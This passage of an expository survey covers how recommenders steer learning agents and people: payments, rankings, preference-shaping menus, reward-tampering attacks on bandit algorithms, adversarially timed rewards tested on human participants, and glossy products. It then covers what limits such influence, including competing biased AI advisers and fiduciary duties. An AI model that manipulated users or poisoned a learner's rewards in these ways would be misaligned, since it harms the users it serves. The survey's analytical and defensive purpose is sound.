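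A payer also takes more account of the learner's interests than an adviser does. If θ_a is the principal's mean reward from arm a, it earns θ_a − (max_b μ̂_b − μ̂_a) by paying for that arm. Since max_b μ̂_b is the same for every arm a, the most profitable arm to pay for is the one with the highest θ_a + μ̂_a, the sum of the principal's and the learner's expected rewards. A shop that earns a small commission on much worse headphones might still recommend them, but it won't pay a customer to buy them.

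Most earlier work assumed that the agent knew the true means. The least payment for each arm was then a fixed number, which the principal could find by raising and lowering its offers. Liu and Ratliff's agent knows only the average of its past rewards, so the least payment changes as that average changes. If arm 2 has averaged 0.5 over ten pulls and then gives a reward of 0 on the eleventh, its average falls to about 0.45 and the least payment rises by the same amount, but the principal can't see why. After 1,000 pulls, a single reward can move the average by no more than 0.001. Bandit algorithms often drop an arm for good once it looks bad, but Liu and Ratliff's still pays the agent to pull such arms occasionally, because this makes later searches for the right payment easier.

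The principal's regret compares its earnings with those of a payer who always knows the least payment the agent will accept. With K arms and T rounds, the regret is of order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors, the same order as when the agent knows the means. The guarantee weakens if the agent also explores at random, even with a probability that shrinks over time. A refusal may then mean that the offer was too low, or only that the agent was exploring. The principal therefore has to repeat its searches for the least payment, and the bound on its regret rises to order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

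A recommender can have low regret and still spend a lot, because the benchmark policy it is compared with also pays every round. If arm 1 is worth 0.8 and the learner knows it, the recommender must pay 0.4 every time the learner pulls arm 2. The recommender does better if the learner never finds out what arm 1 is worth. A short-sighted learner that accepts 0.1 for arm 2 in every round never pulls arm 1, so it never discovers that it should ask for 0.4.

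### Rankings and limited attention

A platform that doesn't want to pay can steer users by choosing the order of the arms. In the ranking model of Agarwal and colleagues, each user looks at the first few arms on the list (the attention window) and picks their favourite from these.

Suppose a fitness app offers three workouts. The user likes stretching best, then jogging, then rowing. The app's payoffs are 0.5 for stretching, 0.9 for jogging and 0.2 for rowing.

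| Order on the list | User looks at one item | User looks at two | User looks at three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jogging, stretching, rowing | Jogging | Stretching | Stretching |
| Jogging, rowing, stretching | Jogging | Jogging | Stretching |

The app does better by putting rowing second than by listing the workouts by its own payoff, as in the first row. Rowing is the worst workout for both sides, but it fills a place that stretching would otherwise take. The user's attention limits this tactic, because to get an item picked by someone who looks at w items, the platform needs at least w − 1 others that the user likes less. A user who looks at more than one workout will therefore never pick rowing, and one who looks at the whole list will always pick their favourite.

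The platform can't force a user to try an item, which makes it harder to learn which items have high payoffs. Agarwal and colleagues still show that the platform's regret can grow as slowly as log T when each item's payoffs come from a fixed distribution, even if an opponent chooses the attention windows. If an opponent chooses the payoffs and the windows come from a known distribution, regret over n items is of order √(nT). Their algorithm breaks ties in favour of items that users have picked less often, so the platform soon collects enough data to correct its estimate of an item it has misjudged.

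These results hold however much the two sides' interests conflict, and they don't require payments, commitment or Bayesian users. But the benchmark is the best ranking, which may fall far short of getting users to pick the platform's favourite item every time.

### Menus that change what the learner likes

A user's choices can change their later preferences. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, model a recommender that shows a menu of k items out of n in each round. The learner's memory v records the share of its past choices that went to each item. Each item i has a score f_i(v), and the learner picks an item from the menu with probability proportional to its score.

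Suppose there are ten items, each menu shows two, and an item's score is 0.1 plus 0.9 times its share of past choices. If all ten start with equal shares, the learner at first chooses the recommender's favourite half the time, whichever item appears beside it. If the recommender always pairs its favourite with the same rival, both items build up large shares, and the favourite is still chosen about 50 per cent of the time. If it rotates the other nine items instead, each of their shares stays small, and the favourite's share climbs to about 89 per cent.

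A formula from a later paper, Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, shows why it stops there. To produce a mix of choices in which item i has share x_i, the recommender has to give the item a "menu time" of

k·(x_i/f_i) / Σ_j (x_j/f_j),

a weighted measure of how often it appears. The mix is possible at the learner's current memory exactly when no item needs a menu time above 1. If all scores were equal and never changed, no item could have a share above 1/k. In the example, the favourite's menu time reaches 1 at 89 per cent, which is the highest steady share that any choice of rivals can produce.

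Agarwal and Brown (2022) prove that even a recommender that knows the scores exactly cannot guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T compared with the best fixed mix of menus. To do well in later rounds, it may have to commit early to a course it cannot reverse, before it knows which items will bring high rewards. Agarwal and Brown therefore compare it only with mixes of choices that it could produce whatever the state of the learner's memory. Against that benchmark, regret is of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors.

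A recommender that doesn't know the scores can observe them only at the learner's current memory, which can be slow to change. After 1,000 choices, raising an item's share from 10 to 55 per cent takes another 1,000 choices of that item alone. Learning the scores at many widely separated memories can therefore take exponentially many rounds. The 2022 algorithm avoids this because it relies on the assumption that the recommender can work out the scores at every memory from those it observes when the items' shares are close to equal.

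Agarwal and Brown think this gives platforms a self-interested reason to keep recommendations varied, since it's hard to draw a user back from a content "rabbit hole". The problem is easier if old choices fade from memory. Their 2024 paper shows that if scores also rise roughly in proportion to familiarity, as in the example, the recommender can compete with almost any mix of choices. Without some such structure, even calculating the reward from the best self-sustaining mix is NP-hard.

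Recommendations can also change the preferences of a whole population. In *Influencing Bandits*, Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir (2024) consider a system designed to make as many people as possible prefer arm 1. It observes which arm each arriving user prefers and recommends one of the two. If the user likes the recommended arm, the population shifts towards that arm. Otherwise, it shifts towards the other.

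The system can therefore promote arm 1 either by showing it to people who will like it or by showing arm 2 to people who will dislike it. Suppose fans of arm 1 like it 90 per cent of the time and arm 2 30 per cent of the time. Fans of arm 2 like it 60 per cent of the time and arm 1 20 per cent of the time. The system should show each group the arm it already prefers. Showing arm 2 to its own fans promotes arm 1 more often than showing them arm 1 would, because they dislike arm 2 in 40 per cent of cases and would like arm 1 in only 20 per cent. Arm 1's share of the population then approaches 80 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if the system recommended arm 1 to everyone.

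### Tampering with the learner's rewards

The methods described so far leave the learner's rewards unchanged, including the one used by the bank that exploited a mean-based saver, which relied on genuine returns. A party that can alter the rewards before the learner records them can steer it much more easily. In this research the learner is usually software, such as an algorithm that chooses which products to display, and the other party may be a seller who writes fake reviews or a criminal who generates fake clicks.

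Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that an attacker who can alter a learner's rewards can make the standard algorithms epsilon-greedy and UCB pull a target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The total change to the rewards grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. The epsilon-greedy result assumes the usual version, in which the learner explores less over time. The attacker doesn't need to know any arm's true mean reward.

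The attacker needs to alter few rewards because it lowers those of the other arms and leaves the target's alone. It acts only when the learner pulls another arm, and the learner returns to those arms less often as the reductions accumulate. Raising the target's rewards would also work, but the attacker would then have to act in almost every round. Jun and colleagues' attacker calculates each reduction from the rewards it has seen, subtracting just enough to keep the other arm's average clearly below the target's. A fixed reduction would fail if it were smaller than the true gap between the arms' average rewards.

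Suppose a UCB learner faces two arms whose rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5, and the target arm's mean is 0.4 lower than the other's. With suitable settings, Jun and colleagues' bounds guarantee with 95 per cent probability that, over a million rounds, the learner pulls the better arm at most 126 times and the alterations to its rewards total at most about 235. If the learner already knew both means, paying it to choose the target arm in every round would cost 400,000.

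Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, extend the attack to any no-regret algorithm under bandit feedback. Their attacker needs to know only how fast the learner's regret grows. Whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker changes the reward to the worst possible value. The no-regret guarantee still holds for these altered rewards, so the learner pulls the target almost always.

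If the target's true reward always stays a fixed distance above the worst possible reward, and regret grows like √T, the total tampering also grows at most like √T. If the target may be the worst arm, the attacker also has to improve the target's rewards slightly, by an amount that shrinks over time. The total then grows like T^(3/4), and Ma and Zhou prove that no attack that works without knowing the learner's algorithm can do fundamentally better. A learner whose regret grows more slowly is easier to attack, because it gives up the other arms sooner.

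Such an attack doesn't always show up in the regret, even when regret is calculated from the true rewards. In Ma and Zhou's example, two products attract equally many clicks, and one seller tampers with the data so that the site always shows its product. The site loses no clicks, so it has no regret, but the other seller gets no exposure.

Ma and Zhou also give coupons as an example of how a seller might alter rewards. Whether a coupon is a payment or a form of tampering depends on how the learner records it. A customer who thinks "these headphones were good value because of the discount" still knows what the headphones are worth, but an algorithm that logs only whether the customer was satisfied attributes the coupon's effect to the headphones.

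### Arranging when rewards arrive

A recommender may be able to control when each arm pays but not how much it pays in total. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested how far this kind of control could influence people. Participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward or a sad face if it didn't. Before each choice, an adversary decided whether each square would pay. Its goal was to get people to choose one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task.

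Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people who had done a version of the task without this adversary. They then trained the adversary against this network by reinforcement learning, which let it try far more strategies than it could have on real people. When they tested the adversary on 157 new participants, the participants chose the target square 70 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for the network.

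The adversary tended to assign rewards to the target square when participants were likely to choose it, and to the other square when they were unlikely to choose it and see the reward. It assigned rewards to both squares equally often, and participants saw only genuine results, but those results were a biased sample that made the target look better than it was.

The method depends on a good model of the learner. *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which introduced the task, illustrates this with simulated learners. A reward schedule optimised for the right model drew 64 per cent of choices to the target. One optimised for the wrong model drew only 53 per cent, less than the 55 per cent from a simple schedule based on intuition.

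Rules designed by intuition can also do very well. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes a rule that Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) entered in a later competition on the same task, with 3,521 participants. The rule was based on the idea that people like regularity. It placed rewards on the target side at regular, slowly lengthening intervals, and broke off the pattern whenever the participant tried the other side. Participants chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that this beat every other entry, but the organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that quantitative models were the most successful approach.

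The participants' loyalty reduced their rewards. Under the regularity rule, those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 rewards on average, while the others earned 24.6. Choosing at random would earn 25 on average.

### Products that look better than they are

A seller who knows which products make a misleading first impression can steer buyers without controlling the products' results. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023), in *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, call such products glossy. In their model, a platform offers a user one of several products at a time. A high-quality product is worth 1 and a low-quality one 0. A user who buys a low-quality product eventually gets bad news about it, but if the product is glossy, the news can arrive only after the gloss wears off.

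The platform charges the highest price the user will accept, which equals the probability the user assigns to the product being good. If neither side knows which products are glossy, the user breaks even on average. Acemoglu and colleagues then suppose that AI lets the platform identify the glossy products from the behaviour of similar customers. The user understands that some products are glossy, but doesn't realise that the platform can tell which ones.

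Suppose the user gives each of two products a 50 per cent chance of being good, and half of all low-quality products start out glossy. The platform knows that only one of the two is glossy. The product without gloss has a two-thirds chance of being good, so a user who pays 0.5 for it gains 0.17 on average at the start. The glossy one is certainly bad, so a user who pays 0.5 for it loses 0.5. If the gloss never wore off, a user who saw no bad news about a product would gradually come to think it was better, and its price would rise towards 0.67.

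The platform's choice of product depends on how long the gloss lasts. If the gloss wears off quickly, bad news about the glossy product will soon end its sales, so the platform prefers the other product, and the platform's extra data helps the user. If the gloss lasts a long time, the glossy product is safer to sell, because the other may produce bad news at any moment. The extra data then harms the user, though the platform's profits rise in both cases.

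Offering more products can increase the harm. In the example, each product has a one-in-four chance of being glossy, so the platform has a 44 per cent chance of stocking at least one glossy product if it carries two products, and a 94 per cent chance if it carries ten. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when gloss is long-lived, adding products lowers the user's expected payoff if the platform already has enough of them and the user initially thinks they are about equally good. The paper appeared in a journal as *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025).

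All this harm depends on the user not knowing what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which a fully Bayesian user draws conclusions from the offer itself and treats any offer other than the most promising product as a sign of manipulation, so the platform cannot use its information.

The table compares these levers with advice.

| Lever | What the recommender controls | What it costs the recommender | What it needs to know | Are the learner's data true? |
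|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Messages | Bad recommendations it has to forgo so that the learner keeps listening | Something about the arms that the learner doesn't know | Yes, though messages may be selective |
| Payments | A bonus on each arm | The gap between the target and the learner's favourite, on every paid pull | The learner's estimates, which it can find by trial and error | Yes, if the learner keeps payments separate from rewards |
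| Rankings and menus | Which arms the learner considers | No payment, but the learner often picks something else | The learner's preferences and how they change | Yes, but only for arms the learner considers and picks |
| Tampering | The rewards the learner records | Alterations that grow like log T against UCB, and more slowly than T against any no-regret learner | The learner's algorithm or how fast its regret grows | No |
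| Timing of rewards | When each arm pays | An equal number of rewards on the other arm | How the learner responds to rewards | Each reward is real, but the sample is biased |
| Glossy products | Which product the learner is offered, and its price | Lost sales once the gloss wears off | Which products are glossy | The experience is real, but bad news comes late |

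## What limits the recommender's influence

The way the learner learns can limit the recommender's influence. If the learner has low swap regret, the recommender's payoff stays close to its commitment value, and a learner who tracks the recommender's reputation can start ignoring its recommendations. Planning ahead, rival recommenders, a legal duty on the recommender, or the learner's own experience may also protect the learner, but each works under narrower conditions than one might expect.

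### A learner who plans ahead

A user can train a recommender by refusing things they don't want to see again. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead a user must look for this to be worthwhile. Users in this model decide deliberately whether to start an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. The algorithm's payoff grows the longer they stay, so it favours items that hold people's attention over items that do them more good.

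In one of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose this listener stays on the platform for ten songs at a time when it plays the singer and five when it plays calm music, but gets a reward of 0.8 from the singer and 1 from calm music. The platform can't yet tell this listener from people who do want the singer, so it starts with the singer.

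Here the users commit first, reversing the roles in Bayesian persuasion. They fix how often they will accept each item, and the platform, which has enough data to know these habits, makes the most profitable recommendations in response. If the listener always refuses the singer, the first refusal reveals what kind of user this is, and the platform switches to calm music. The listener loses 0.8 in that interaction and gains 0.2 in every later one. If each interaction counts γ times as much as the one before, refusing is worthwhile when

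0.2·γ/(1 − γ) > 0.8, or equivalently γ > 0.8.

Shirali restates this in terms of the user's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of interactions the user takes into account. The horizon has to exceed

r_b/(r_b − r_a),

where r_b is the reward from the item the user prefers and r_a the reward from the tempting one. This critical horizon is 5 interactions in the example. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time and loses 0.2 per interaction for the whole session. If the singer were worth 0.95, the critical horizon would be 20, although a listener who gave in would then lose only 0.05 each time.

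Steering is easier when the listener can send a signal that takes a little effort. Suppose the platform adds a "not interested" button, and the effort of clicking it lowers the listener's payoff by 0.05. The click reveals the listener's type, so the listener no longer has to refuse the singer outright. But a platform that knew the listener's tastes would still play the singer to someone who always accepted, because ten songs are more profitable than five. The listener therefore has to accept the singer less than half the time. Clicking and accepting just under half the time is worth about 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 in the first interaction, compared with 0 for always refusing. The critical horizon falls from 5 to 3.25.

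Users don't need foresight if enough of the audience wants calm music, because the platform then starts with calm music and nobody has to refuse anything. In the example, this takes two thirds of the audience if each group refuses the music it likes less.

The listener can influence the platform because the platform also earns something from calm music. If it earned nothing from calm music, refusals could at most make it indifferent between calm music and the alternative. Similarly, customers of a shop that earns a commission only on arm 2 can deny it sales but can't give it a reason to recommend arm 1. Shirali also assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, but users who rely heavily on recommendations may not know this.

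### Rival recommenders

A second recommender may reveal what the first one hides. In the two-arm example, suppose a rival shop earns 1 whenever the learner pulls arm 1, and both shops can publish any evidence about that arm. If the learner is left unsure but leans towards one arm, the shop that profits from the other arm gains by adding evidence that sometimes changes the learner's mind. So the only stable outcome is full disclosure, which cuts arm 2's share from 75 to 50 per cent and raises the learner's reward from 0.5 to 0.6.

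If the rival also earned its commission on arm 2, neither shop would want to reveal more than the scheme that gets arm 2 pulled 75 per cent of the time. Full disclosure would also be an equilibrium, since neither shop could hide what the other revealed, but both would prefer the less informative equilibrium.

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) give a general condition under which competition between senders can't reduce the information revealed. Whatever the others reveal, each sender must be able to produce on its own any more informative outcome that the senders could produce together. In such a setting, which they call Blackwell-connected, no equilibrium is less informative than what the senders would choose if they colluded. If one were, at least one sender would prefer the collusive outcome and could produce it alone by revealing more.

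Their example of two drug companies shows what can happen otherwise. Each drug has a 20 per cent chance of working well for a given consumer. Half the consumers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can reveal how well its own drug works for each consumer, or reveal nothing.

| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
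|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25% each | Company 1: 40%, company 2: 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | Company 1: 20%, company 2: 40% | 34% each |

The percentages are shares of all consumers. Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. If the companies had colluded, both would have revealed their results. The condition fails because neither company can test the other's drug. If each could, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

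Competition among many senders can help the receiver even when each sender can speak only about its own product. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that senders competing for one receiver reveal more as their number grows, and approach full disclosure in the limit. In an experiment also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that two competing senders who spoke in turn revealed more in total than a single sender did.

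Gentzkow and Kamenica's result also assumes that information is free and that senders act simultaneously. If senders take turns, each may withhold information to avoid prompting further disclosures. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, adding senders can leave a receiver worse off, because each sender discloses less when it expects others to disclose.

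Competing recommenders can also serve the learner well if their biases cancel. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AI models, each sponsored by a drug company. Each model's payoff rewards patients' recovery but also favours its sponsor's drug. If every company has a model in the market, these biases cancel, and the average of the models' payoffs equals the doctor's own payoff plus a constant.

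Collina and colleagues prove that if some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs is within ε of the user's payoff, up to a constant, then in every equilibrium the user gets at most 2ε less than with one perfectly aligned adviser. This holds whenever an aligned adviser could tell the user which action is best. If the user lost more than 2ε in some equilibrium, a switch to full honesty would raise the weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, so at least one adviser would gain by becoming honest.

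The argument applies only if the advisers care somewhat about the user's results. Two shops that care only about commissions don't meet this condition, since no average of their payoffs depends on whether arm 1 is good. They still disclose everything in the two-arm example because their interests are directly opposed.

### Platforms that compete through their algorithms

Competition for users works differently when a platform's quality depends on how many users it has. In *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022) study two platforms that each choose a bandit algorithm, after which users pick a platform and stay with it throughout. Each platform wants as many users as possible and has no stake in which arms they pull, so one might expect competition to give users the best algorithm.

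Competition between platforms limits a recommender's influence over a single user, because the platform with the better algorithm wins that user. It may not do so when there are many users and each platform learns only from its own users' data. Suppose the best algorithm would earn a lone user 0.6 per round, but would earn 1,000 users 0.8 each because it would learn from all of them. A platform that already has all 1,000 can run a worse algorithm that earns them only 0.6 each. A user who left would be alone on the other platform and get at most 0.6 there, so no user gains by leaving. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every level of quality between the lone-user and all-user optimums can occur in equilibrium.

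The platform can use this gap for its own ends. In the example, it could promote arms that pay it a commission until users lost 0.2 per round, and still keep every user. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that revenue from promoting certain content could push a market towards the lower end of the range. A new competitor doesn't solve the problem unless users move to it together, because a user acting alone would switch only if the incumbent's quality fell below what a lone user could get elsewhere.

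Regulators have considered making platforms share their data, which would remove the incumbent's advantage. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that platforms can explore too little when both learn from every user's results, because each user prefers a platform that explores less and relies on discoveries made by the other's users. In the two-arm problems the researchers construct, users do at least as well as a lone user would, but never as well as they could if everyone shared the work of exploring.

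### Duties towards the learner

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a legal duty to use what they know in their client's interest. Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, apply a weaker form of this duty to a recommender that serves a series of one-time users. Each arm has a fixed reward that nobody knows until someone pulls it, and without advice every user would pull arm 1, the default. The recommender may choose among arms at random, but the lottery it uses for each user must satisfy

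Σ_a p_a·E[X_a | h] ≥ E[X_1 | h],

where p_a is the probability of recommending arm a, X_a is that arm's reward and h is everything the recommender has observed so far. Economists call this an individual-rationality constraint. It is stricter than the obedience constraint in one respect, because it has to hold given what the recommender actually knows and not just on average.

In one example, arm 1 is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 0 to 30, arm 2 from 0 to 20, and arm 3 from 0 to 10, so their averages are 15, 10 and 5. The first user gets arm 1. If it is worth 8, the recommender may try arm 2, whose average is 10. It can't recommend arm 3 on its own, because that averages only 5, but it can use a lottery that picks arm 3 with a 40 per cent chance and arm 2 with a 60 per cent chance, which averages exactly 8.

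The order of exploration matters. If the recommender tries arm 2 first and finds it is worth 8 or less, it has nothing good enough to balance arm 3 and can never try it. The algorithm therefore plans the early lotteries by working backwards from every possible result. Once it finds an arm better than the default, it uses that arm's extra reward to offset further exploration. If arm 2 is worth 9, for example, each later user can have a one-in-four chance of testing arm 3, because ¼·5 + ¾·9 = 8. After these tests, everyone gets the best arm found. With many users, the average reward approaches the highest possible under the constraint. Bahar and colleagues also give a version that rational users would follow, which hides each exploring user at random in a larger group.

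The duty rules out much useful exploration. If arm 1 is worth 11, arm 2 has a 43 per cent chance of being better, but the recommender is never allowed to test it. In this example, exploration ends after the first user about 65 per cent of the time. Bahar and colleagues construct cases where the average user would do many times better without the duty, and others where the average user would do at most 8/7 times as well.

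Their recommender is benevolent, so the duty only stops it from sacrificing a few users to benefit the rest. A recommender that earns a commission would lose more from the duty. In the original two-arm example, its best scheme recommends arm 2 half the time when arm 1 is good. The duty forbids this, since a recommender that knows arm 1 is worth 0.8 can't send the learner to an arm worth 0.4. It can still recommend arm 2 when arm 1 is bad, so the outcome is the same as under full disclosure.

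With three arms, the same duty can still allow a recommender to be very biased. Suppose the default is worth 0.5, arm 2 is worth 0.9 and arm 3 is worth 0.1. The recommender knows these values and earns a commission only on arm 3, and its users follow its advice. Bahar and colleagues also define two stricter duties, which the table includes.

| Duty | What the recommender can do | User's expected reward |
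|---|---|---|
| None | Always recommend arm 3 | 0.1 |
| The lottery must match the default on average | Recommend arm 3 half the time and arm 2 otherwise | 0.5 |
| Every recommended arm must match the default | Recommend the default or arm 2 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Always recommend the arm that looks best | Recommend arm 2 | 0.9 |

Bahar and colleagues' planner uses the surplus from a good arm to explore, while this recommender uses it to recommend the worst arm. The duty to recommend only arms that match the default prevents this, but a recommender with a commission on the default could still say nothing about arm 2. Only the strictest duty removes the bias completely, and it also makes the recommender a greedy learner that rarely explores.

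A Bayesian learner already does at least as well on average with advice as without it, so a duty to leave users no worse off on average would add nothing. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much better than this minimum the learner does. Their learner guesses the digits in a string of ones and zeros and wants to get as many right as possible, while the recommender wants it to guess 1 as often as possible. The learner gains nothing from the recommender's best scheme if the digits are independent. It can gain if they are related, because information about one digit also reveals something about others, but its score never rises by more than half.

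A useful duty therefore has to depend on what the recommender knows, which is hard for an outsider to verify. A shop that knew arm 1 was good could violate the duty and claim it had no evidence about either arm.

### The learner's own experience

A learner that tries arms independently can check the recommender's advice. In D'Antoni and colleagues' two-round model, the learner's ability to run its own test determines the lowest payoff it will accept. Relying on advice can weaken this protection, even when the advice is good.

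Rafieian and Zuo, in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, use film ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset, to simulate viewers. They chose 400 people who had each rated more than 420 films and set aside 20 of each person's films as a test. The simulated viewers start out unsure which film features they like and learn only by watching. Some choose their own films, while others always follow a recommender that has learned from thousands of other people's ratings.

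Users who follow the recommender get better films. Its picks are better even than those of a simulated user who knows their own tastes from the start, because that user can judge a film only by features visible in advance. But followers learn less about their own tastes. Rafieian and Zuo measure this effect by counterfactual regret, the loss a follower would suffer if they had to choose alone in a given round. It stays higher than the regret of users who have always chosen for themselves.

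Their recommender has the same objective as the user, and they argue that a misaligned one would do more harm. Such a recommender could benefit directly from its users' dependence. Suppose its best picks are worth 0.8 per round to a user who could earn 0.6 alone. It can promote the options it prefers until the user loses 0.2 per round. If long reliance reduces what the user could earn alone to 0.5, that loss can reach 0.3.

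Relying on the recommender also makes its bias harder to notice. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 1 half the time, arm 2 gives one 40 per cent of the time, and the recommender always names arm 2. Even a learner that knows arm 2's reward rate exactly needs about 100 pulls of arm 1 before the difference between the arms equals two standard errors. If the learner ignores the advice and pulls arm 1 in only 1 per cent of rounds, those 100 pulls take about 10,000 rounds.

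Rafieian and Zuo simulate users whose recommender is unavailable at random 30 per cent of the time. These users become about as good at choosing alone as users who never had a recommender, and they watch films nearly as good as those watched by users who always follow one. The simulated users learn by Bayes's rule, so real viewers might gain less from practice at choosing alone.

A recommender can also learn less when people follow its advice blindly. In *Deviation-Based Learning*, a navigation app has traffic data, while local drivers know which roads are dangerous. The app learns about the roads when drivers ignore its advice. But once its advice is fairly good, drivers follow it every time, and their choices no longer reveal what they know. The number of drivers the app needs for each further improvement then grows exponentially.

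An app that can also tell drivers it is "on the fence" between two routes avoids this problem. Drivers then use their own knowledge in close cases, and the app learns from their choices. In one simulation, this extra message reduced the drivers' total losses by 99 per cent. A recommender with a commission would have little incentive to send it, because close cases are where it can steer the learner most easily.
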